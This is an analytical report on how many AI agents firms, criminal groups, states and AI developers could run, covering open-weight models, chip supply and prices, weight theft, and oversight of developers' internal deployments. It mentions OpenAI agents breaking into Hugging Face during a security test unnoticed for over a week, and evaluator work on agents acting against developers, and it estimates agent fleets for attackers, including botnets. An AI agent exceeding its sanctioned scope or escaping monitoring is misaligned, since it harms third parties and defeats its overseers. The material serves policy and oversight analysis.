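K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits, so like Kimi K3 it is too big for a machine with eight B200s. It would fit on eight B300s, which have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with K2.6's 32 billion, so a rack could run only about a third as many agents of it as of K2.6.

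### What a firm, a criminal group and a state could run

An average Blackwell rack can run 3,600 agents on Kimi K2.6, each with 25,000 tokens of context. These estimates start from that figure and assume that the number of agents is inversely proportional to the parameters used per token. The hardware amounts are examples of what each actor might afford.

| Actor | Hardware | Agents on Kimi K2.6 | Agents on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Rent per day at $3 to $5 per chip-hour |
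|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | One machine of eight chips | Up to 400 | Up to 120 | $600 to $1,000 |
| Criminal group | 2 racks | 7,200 | 2,200 | $10,000 to $17,000 |
| State | 1,000 racks | 3.6 million | 1.1 million | $5 million to $9 million |

With 128,000 tokens of context, all the agent counts would be about twelve times smaller. The small firm's figure is the least certain because a single machine loads the same weights for fewer agents, which makes it less efficient than a full rack. In the Artificial Analysis test, eight H200s would have run only about 11 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

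The firm would also need people who can keep the system working. In Mozilla's survey of developers, projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. Mozilla attributes this more to the available tools than to the models. About a quarter of respondents said they had difficulty deploying, hosting or scaling open models.

A criminal group would face the same difficulty and would also have to get past the cloud company's checks, perhaps with a front company. But it might not need thousands of agents. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws for which Mozilla had published fixes but not yet sent them to users. An agent could work out the flaw from the fix and attack people still waiting for the update. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

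A state is more likely to buy chips than rent them. At Dean's price, 1,000 racks would cost about $3.6 billion, which many governments could afford. That is about 2 per cent of the number of Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Export controls would make it hard for China or Russia to buy the racks openly, so for those governments the supply of chips matters more than the choice of model.

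### Models that run at home

Much smaller models can run on a single gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed frontier models in performance by a year or less.

Epoch AI's later scores allow a rough check of the delay. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and scored 144.9. At four bits, its weights take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. Qwen's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the true delay could be shorter or longer than ten months.

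Extra computation can help small models too. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique in which a model writes many answers and repeatedly combines them into better ones. With it, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini.

One graphics card can run only a few agents with long contexts. But an attacker who controlled 10,000 infected home computers with suitable cards could run one agent on each without renting any hardware. No cloud company would see the deployment, and each owner might notice only a slow computer and a higher electricity bill. The agents would be well behind the frontier and might do badly on long attacks, but they could still do work for which an older model is good enough.

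### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it as freely as an open-weight model, without waiting for open models to catch up. Even the largest models' weights are small enough to steal. If Anthropic's Fable 5 is about the size of Kimi K3, as Quilici and colleagues believe, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours.

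Theft is a rarer route because the developer guards the weights, and a thief would also have to work out how to run a model built for someone else's software. A state could do this more easily than a criminal group. But if the thief published the files, one theft could give everyone access to the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

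Distillation can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations, suggested Z.ai might have distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven.

### Whether vetting by model providers still matters

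Ansari cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make governing AI through a few companies partly obsolete. A customer whom OpenAI turns away can download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day. Goemans and colleagues argue that safeguards on closed models rely on those models staying ahead of open-weight ones, and that anyone who can pay for more computation per task can reduce that lead. Large deployers are most able to do this.

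Attacks that vetting might once have stopped no longer need a model whose provider vets its customers. The GTG-1002 spies used Claude in September 2025, when the most capable Claude model on sale was Opus 4.1. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.1 at 144.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. If general scores are a fair guide, the same group could now run its campaign with Kimi K2.6 on its own chips, without any accounts that Anthropic could ban.

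Vetting still protects against misuse of abilities that only the newest closed models have, until open-weight models catch up. AISI describes this as a short window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders have used this window to find flaws. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers may use, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But a window of a few months helps only organisations that install repairs within that time.

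Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

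The critic's point about speed seems stronger for large deployments. A bank and a gang can download the same model on the same day, but the gang can start its agents at once, while the bank must test every repair before installing it. Open models help most with defensive work that must stay private, because an organisation can search its own code for flaws without showing the code to a model provider.

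### Attempts to restrict open releases

According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models covers certain closed models but, The Next Web reports, not yet open ones.

An American ban would also have missed most of these models. Mozilla lists the ten models that had the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many providers. Eight were open-weight, and Chinese companies made seven of those eight. A ban could have stopped American companies from hosting them, but it could not have recalled the copies people already had.

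Developers have been inconsistent about releasing weights. Moonshot removed the security data and held back K3.1 Pro's weights for 12 days after it began selling access. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November, as it had done with Qwen3-Max a year earlier. Amazon, Mistral and Baidu published new weights in the last months of 2026.

A delay between selling access and publishing weights gives governments time to test a model. UK AISI and CAISI published their first findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot still released the weights.

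## How fast chip supply and efficiency widen access

Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, so the number of agents an outsider can run depends mainly on how many chips it can get and how much each chip produces. Chip makers are quickly increasing both the supply of chips and the output of each one. But the outsider competes for those chips with companies that are growing even faster, so a larger world supply may not let it run more agents.

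### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes the equivalent of over 13 million H100s to Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. It divides that revenue among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, then uses the price of each type to estimate the number sold.

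Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90 per cent confidence interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips. The total leaves out smaller chip makers. It also includes old chips that may have been scrapped, but Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because most of the stock is so new.

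Chips also take time to install. Chips equal to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

### Growth in supply and demand

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. The estimate uses the model of inference described earlier. Total arithmetic speed is growing 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. Epoch AI found little difference between short and long requests.

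This growth rate is for a model the size of Kimi K2.6 running on Nvidia's newest chips, so it excludes any gains from smaller or better-designed models. It also assumes that chip production and design keep improving at their recent pace.

Demand for tokens may be growing about tenfold a year. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products, and the research firm Exponential View estimated about 5 billion per second for all providers. Both totals were roughly ten times those of a year earlier.

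Epoch AI also estimated demand from the number of software engineers. The world has about 30 million, and about 47 per cent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all of these daily users consumed as many tokens as Meta's employees or Apple's heaviest users, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could supply 20 billion per second with short inputs, which would be plenty for chatbots, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which may be far too little for coding agents.

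The tenfold figure is much less reliable than the 3.4 figure. It combines input and output tokens, and it counts a token from a tiny model that summarises search results the same as one from a frontier model. Some of the growth came from price cuts and more efficient models, so the figure doesn't show how fast demand would grow at a fixed price. Epoch AI concludes only that demand is probably growing faster than supply.

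### Who uses the chips

Five cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about a quarter and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

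The companies that use the chips are often not the ones that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents others to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

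| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share if 16 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

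The five together used about 38 per cent of the chips then running, or 51 per cent if only 12 million chips were running. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. The remaining chips ran open-weight models, smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific software.

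OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the three. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using the power needs of the models Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending gave almost the same number, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies mainly on an investor memo in which its rival OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.

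OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimates put their combined total at 595,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 2.9 million a year later. That is almost fivefold growth, while the world's stock tripled, so their share of running chips would have risen from about 11 per cent to 18 per cent.

The two companies seem to have continued to gain share in 2026. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in August that they would take about 30 per cent of the computing power added during the year. If the world's stock of computing power triples again, that would raise their share of it to about 26 per cent. In September, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported enough contracts that Anthropic should keep growing for years.

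On the same assumptions, the computing power outside the two companies would still grow from about 13 million H100-equivalents to 35 million. That is 2.7 times as much, but a smaller share of the total.

Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last with a calculation it calls naive. If the top two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world, they reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that they could grow only about as fast as chip production. A rival with its own chips, such as Google, could prevent them from reaching those shares.

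### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how greater compute efficiency helps small and large buyers at the same time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so the actors with the largest budgets can reach levels no one could reach before.

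Their model concerns the cost of training. If i is the money a developer spends, f_h the conversion from money to computer operations and f_a the conversion from operations to performance, then performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues cite findings that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the number needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of more than 200.

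Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The largest developer reaches that level first. A few years later a medium-sized company can afford the same ability, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest developer has moved on to abilities that neither has. Developers increase this lead when they raise their spending each year or keep their best algorithms secret.

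In its central scenario, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from about 10 by 2026 to over 200 by the start of 2030. But it projects that only about 11 models released in 2030 will have used at least a tenth as many operations as the largest.

Open-weight releases speed up the access effect, because an actor that downloads a model pays only to run it. The same distinction applies to running models. Over time, the actor's budget can run more agents of a fixed ability, while a company with a thousand times that budget can run far more of them or much better ones.

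The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Some attacks may have such a ceiling. GLM-5.3 built a working Firefox attack for about $1,000, and an attacker who can do that has little use for a stronger model. Cheaper computing lets the attacker target more programs, while a defender's better model helps only if the defender also releases fixes sooner.

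### Falling and rising prices

The price of a given level of AI ability fell roughly tenfold a year for four years, according to *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* by Wing VC, which invests in technology companies. In its best-known example, the price of text as good as that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents by late 2024. GPT-3 was far too weak to run a useful agent, so the example doesn't show that agents will become cheaper at the same rate.

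New chips contributed to the fall. SemiAnalysis finds that Blackwell chips running frontier workloads in 2026 can produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation did a year earlier. Even if a Blackwell chip costs three times as much to rent, each token would cost a tenth as much. But a 30-fold gain is the high end of what operators can expect, and those with poor software will gain less.

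Frontier prices, however, have risen in 2026. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 in May and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September. With 25 input tokens per output token and 80 per cent of input cached, as in the earlier cost estimates, an Astra agent that writes continuously would cost about $400 a day. A budget of $36,000 a day buys 1,000 agents on Kimi K2.6, 200 on Claude Opus 4.7 or 90 on Astra.

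This rise may not last. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI launched GPT-4o at between a quarter and a sixth of GPT-4's price. A stronger model may also finish a job with fewer tokens, so its price per job can fall while its price per token rises. Still, the prices fit Pilz and colleagues' distinction between last year's capabilities, which have become much cheaper, and the newest ones, which buyers must outbid each other to get.

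### A constant share of a growing supply

An actor with 0.001 per cent of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimate would hold 34 chips, or about half a rack. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, those chips would produce 5,000 of the 500 million output tokens per second, enough for about 140 agents writing 35 tokens per second each.

If world capacity grows 3.4 times a year and the actor keeps its share, the number of agents after t years is

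N = 140 × 3.4^t

After three years the actor can run about 5,600 agents. If world capacity only doubled each year, it could run about 1,100.

However, keeping a constant share is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. An actor that spent the same amount each year would have about 310 agents after three years. To have 5,600, it would need to spend about 18 times as much. The 30 per cent figure probably understates the gain for agents, because it measures arithmetic performance, and Blackwell chips improved much more at running large models than at arithmetic.

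The actor does worse still if it buys tokens at market prices and demand outgrows supply. Suppose that demand at today's price grows tenfold each year, supply grows 3.4 times, and buyers respond to a 1 per cent rise in price by buying 1 per cent fewer tokens. The price then rises by a factor of 10/3.4, or about 2.9, each year. If the actor's spending stays constant, the number of agents it can run falls from 140 to about 50 after one year and 6 after three. To run 5,600 agents after three years, it would have to spend a thousand times as much.

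Better models would offset some of this. If the number of operations needed by a model of the same ability halved every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image classifiers, the actor would have about 90 agents after three years.

| What the actor does | Agents now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its share of world capacity | 140 | 490 | 5,600 |
| Spends a constant amount, with chips 30% more cost-effective each year | 140 | 190 | 310 |
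| Spends a constant amount, with token prices rising 2.9 times a year | 140 | 50 | 6 |
| The same, with models of equal ability needing half the operations every nine months | 140 | 120 | 90 |

The third row can't hold for three years across the whole market. Total spending on tokens would have to rise a thousandfold. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone would go from $30 billion in spring 2026 to $30 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's economic output. Buyers would cut back long before then. If they cut back twice as sharply as assumed, the actor would keep 28 agents instead of 6. But prices could plausibly rise this fast for a year, and rents for some chips almost did in 2026.

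### Chip rents in 2026

Chip rents were expected to fall as Blackwell chips became common, but they rose. SemiAnalysis surveys over 100 buyers and sellers each month, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then on-demand chips had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but prices also rose by other measures.

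Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, reported in October that rents had risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent. The H200's rent may have risen faster than the H100's because the H200 has more memory, so eight of them can hold a large open-weight model that eight H100s can't.

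Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows advertised prices at 75 providers and groups the chips by age. His figures show a much wider gap between new and old chips:

| Chips | Source | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Released in 2024 or later | Sarı | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
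| Released from 2020 to 2023 | Sarı | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
| Older | Sarı | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

At $5.45 an hour each, eight of the newest chips would cost about $1,050 a day, slightly more than the top of the range assumed earlier for a small firm. Sarı's medians are rough because the mix of chips and providers changes from month to month. Advertised prices can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

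A shortage can also end quickly. H100 rents fell from $8 an hour to $2, partly because companies resold reserved capacity they didn't need, according to an analysis by Eugene Cheah, who runs a company that hosts AI models (cited in Willison, 2024). In November 2025 so many B200s reached the market that they cost only 28 cents an hour more than H200s, Tunguz found, but the gap had grown to $1.80 by the following April.

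### Shortages of memory and power

Memory chips became one of the main limits on supply in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that first-quarter contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres as a result. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* later put the rise in memory prices at tenfold in a year. Expensive memory is a particular problem for agents because their caches use so much of it.

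Electricity limits how many data centres companies can build. Gas turbines power many data centres, and Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports that turbine makers have sold all they can produce until at least 2030. An H200 needs about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, and a GB300 about 1.9. At the rates Artificial Analysis measured, the GB300 would run over 25 times as many agents per kilowatt, so a company short of power has a strong reason to replace its old chips. Blockworks concludes that such a company might as well keep them because newer chips draw more power, but that seems wrong for agents.

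Power also matters much less to a small actor than to the industry. A million coding agents on GB300s would need about 33 megawatts for chips and servers, less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025. Someone who wants a few thousand agents needs only a rack or two in a building that already has power.

These shortages may last for years. Tunguz (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that demand for computing will exceed supply through 2029. But banks and investors wrongly expected H100 rental prices to collapse in 2026, so such forecasts deserve little weight.

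### Older chips and other makers' chips

In early 2026, very few of the older chips used by leading developers were becoming available to outsiders. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers were renewing their H100 and H200 contracts, some until 2028 and at the same price they had agreed two or three years before.

Older chips would help less than you might expect from their number. In the Artificial Analysis test, an H200 ran 1.4 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if it rented for the H100's price of $2.74 an hour, each agent would cost about $2 an hour. A GB300 rented at $5.45 an hour would run 57.5 agents at about 9 cents an hour each. Older chips are more useful for small models that fit easily in their memory.

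Chips from companies other than Nvidia make up about a third of the world's stock, but most aren't openly available. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns TPUs, its own chips, equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. Google uses many itself and rents others to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Amazon built a site in Indiana with about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic is the site's only or main user. These chips may still help outsiders indirectly, because every developer that moves to them leaves more Nvidia chips for others.

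Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Chinese companies' stock grew from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The world's stock grew faster. Legal imports could speed up China's growth. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia might ship up to a million H200s to China under the January 2026 rule, which would nearly double the Chinese stock.

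Rental prices suggest that chips are scarce in China too. In September 2026, an H100 server cost 87,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) a month on an annual lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. One customer offered 100,000 yuan for a short lease and couldn't find a machine. Servers with Huawei's 910C chip cost 66,000 yuan, and owners were offering 158 of them. A Chinese company that can adapt its software to Huawei's chips may therefore find capacity more easily.

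### Signs that access is widening

The most direct sign would be a fall in the cost of running one agent on an open-weight model close to the frontier:

cost per agent-hour = hourly rent per chip / agents per chip

The cost of running an agent can fall while chip rents rise. If the B200's rent more than doubles but better software triples the number of agents it can run, each agent becomes cheaper. However, the model used to measure this cost has to be updated as the frontier advances. The cost of running Kimi K2.6 will almost certainly keep falling, but that would show that an old ability is spreading, not that outsiders are catching up.

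Availability matters as much as price, because low prices don't help a newcomer who can't find chips to rent. One sign of wider access would be that a company with no history could rent a full Blackwell rack for a week without a large deposit. In the spring of 2026, such a company would have struggled to find even 64 older chips. Another sign would be leading developers letting their H100 contracts end instead of renewing them.

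Epoch AI's next estimates of who uses the world's chips will show whether OpenAI and Anthropic took as much of the new supply as Patel expected. If their share stops rising while total supply keeps tripling, other users' supply will grow at least as fast as theirs. If their share passes 40 or 50 per cent, other users may still have more chips each year but will depend increasingly on the chips those two companies don't take.

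Subletting also widens access to chips. SemiAnalysis has heard of companies that divide up the clusters they rent and sublet the parts. A subtenant may get a few dozen chips that no cloud company would have rented to it, and the cluster's cloud provider may never learn its name.

Access could widen fastest if the AI business did badly. In October 2026, investors sold shares in debt-laden cloud companies because they doubted spending on AI would pay off. If demand fell, companies with long contracts would try to resell capacity they no longer needed, as they did in 2024, when rents fell by three-quarters even though no new chip had come out. These sellers would also have less reason to turn away customers they knew little about.

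## Deployments inside the developers, and who should have access

The developers that compete with everyone else for chips also run their own agents, and nobody vets these developers as customers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform, while a customer on its Scale tier can run about 500 on Opus 5.5. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single security test, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

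### The capacity developers keep for themselves

Thirty thousand agents probably take up only a small part of Anthropic's hardware. If its models need four times as much hardware per token as Kimi K2.6 (roughly the ratio inferred from prices for GPT-5.5), the agents would need about 33 Blackwell racks with 25,000 tokens of input per request, or 375 racks with 128,000. The computing power of 375 racks is equivalent to about 67,500 H100s, or 6 per cent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A customer running 30,000 agents continuously at Opus 4.7 list prices would spend $5.4 million a day.

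Epoch AI found from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and its own research and training. Half of its computing power at the end of that year was equivalent to about 870,000 H100s. One per cent of that half could run about 43,000 coding agents, under the same assumption about model size.

Internal teams can also use models that nobody outside the company has, and can turn off the filters that apply to customers. Outsiders have few ways to measure the results. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

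### Safety frameworks and internal monitoring

Each developer's main check on itself is its safety framework, a document that names dangerous abilities and commits the company to stronger protections once a model has them. The developer sets the thresholds for these abilities and usually decides whether a model has reached one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

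Most thresholds also describe what a model can do, whereas a large deployment may be dangerous because of its size. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies require an extra review when they deploy a model with much more computation per task. A company could apply the same rule to the number of agents, so that a team would need approval before starting 10,000 of them.

Internal monitoring means recording what the agents do and looking for signs of trouble, often with another AI model. It works only if it covers every deployment and someone acts on the warnings. OpenAI took over a week to recognise the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents.

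Outsiders had begun to examine internal agents before that attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk that agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. The assessment was a one-month pilot, so it did not cover what the same companies did in July.

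Most other outside tests took place shortly before a model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge.

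Anthropic began with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, which studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

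| Developer | Evaluator | Work agreed | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Six people with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological part of the August risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and simulated attacks | Early stage, with limited access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Signs of subversion in training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months |
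| OpenAI | METR | The largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Access limited to the agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the pledge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

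OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes internal deployment in its scope and says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. But according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

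In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, given how narrow the access is.

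Independence is a harder problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. A month later, Anthropic agreed to publication without a veto, which answers part of the complaint. But Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and those supervisors have legal authority. Six people would also each have to watch 5,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform alone.

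Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no one who does significant other business with a developer should do this work.

By December 2026 the pledge had produced more agreements than findings. METR had published its review of Anthropic's risk report, while Apollo's four months of work at OpenAI will run until at least March 2027. The work mostly concerns models that disobey their developers, and none of the announced assessments covers whether a developer's own leaders could misuse obedient agents.

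### State law, European law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering developers' internal use of their models. A large developer must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so neither law had placed an auditor inside a developer by December 2026.

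ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The claim is untested, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that a voluntary evaluator might never see.

In the White House accord of September 2026, developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of keeping that promise. The accord is voluntary, so a company could end its pilots without breaking the law.

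The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models and systems that companies put on the European market or whose output people use there, so a model that an American developer runs only for its own research may fall outside it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that the Act relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to supervise agents. It also finds that the Act does too little to spread the benefits of agents fairly.

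### Governments as customers and owners

A government is the easiest customer to identify but one of the hardest to refuse. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At Opus 4.7 list prices, $200 million would pay for about 3,000 agents writing continuously for a year. Anthropic also offers American national security agencies versions of Claude that refuse less often when handling classified material.

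Governments can add material to a model that its developer can't test. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "asset gain" and give undisclosed software flaws and classified weapons research as examples. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. Few actors hold such material, so the number of dangerous deployments may be small, but outsiders have almost no way to estimate what each one can do.

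A government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips doesn't need a provider, so courts, legislatures and internal inspectors would have to check how it uses the model, and secrecy may prevent them from doing so. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The argument against narrow access

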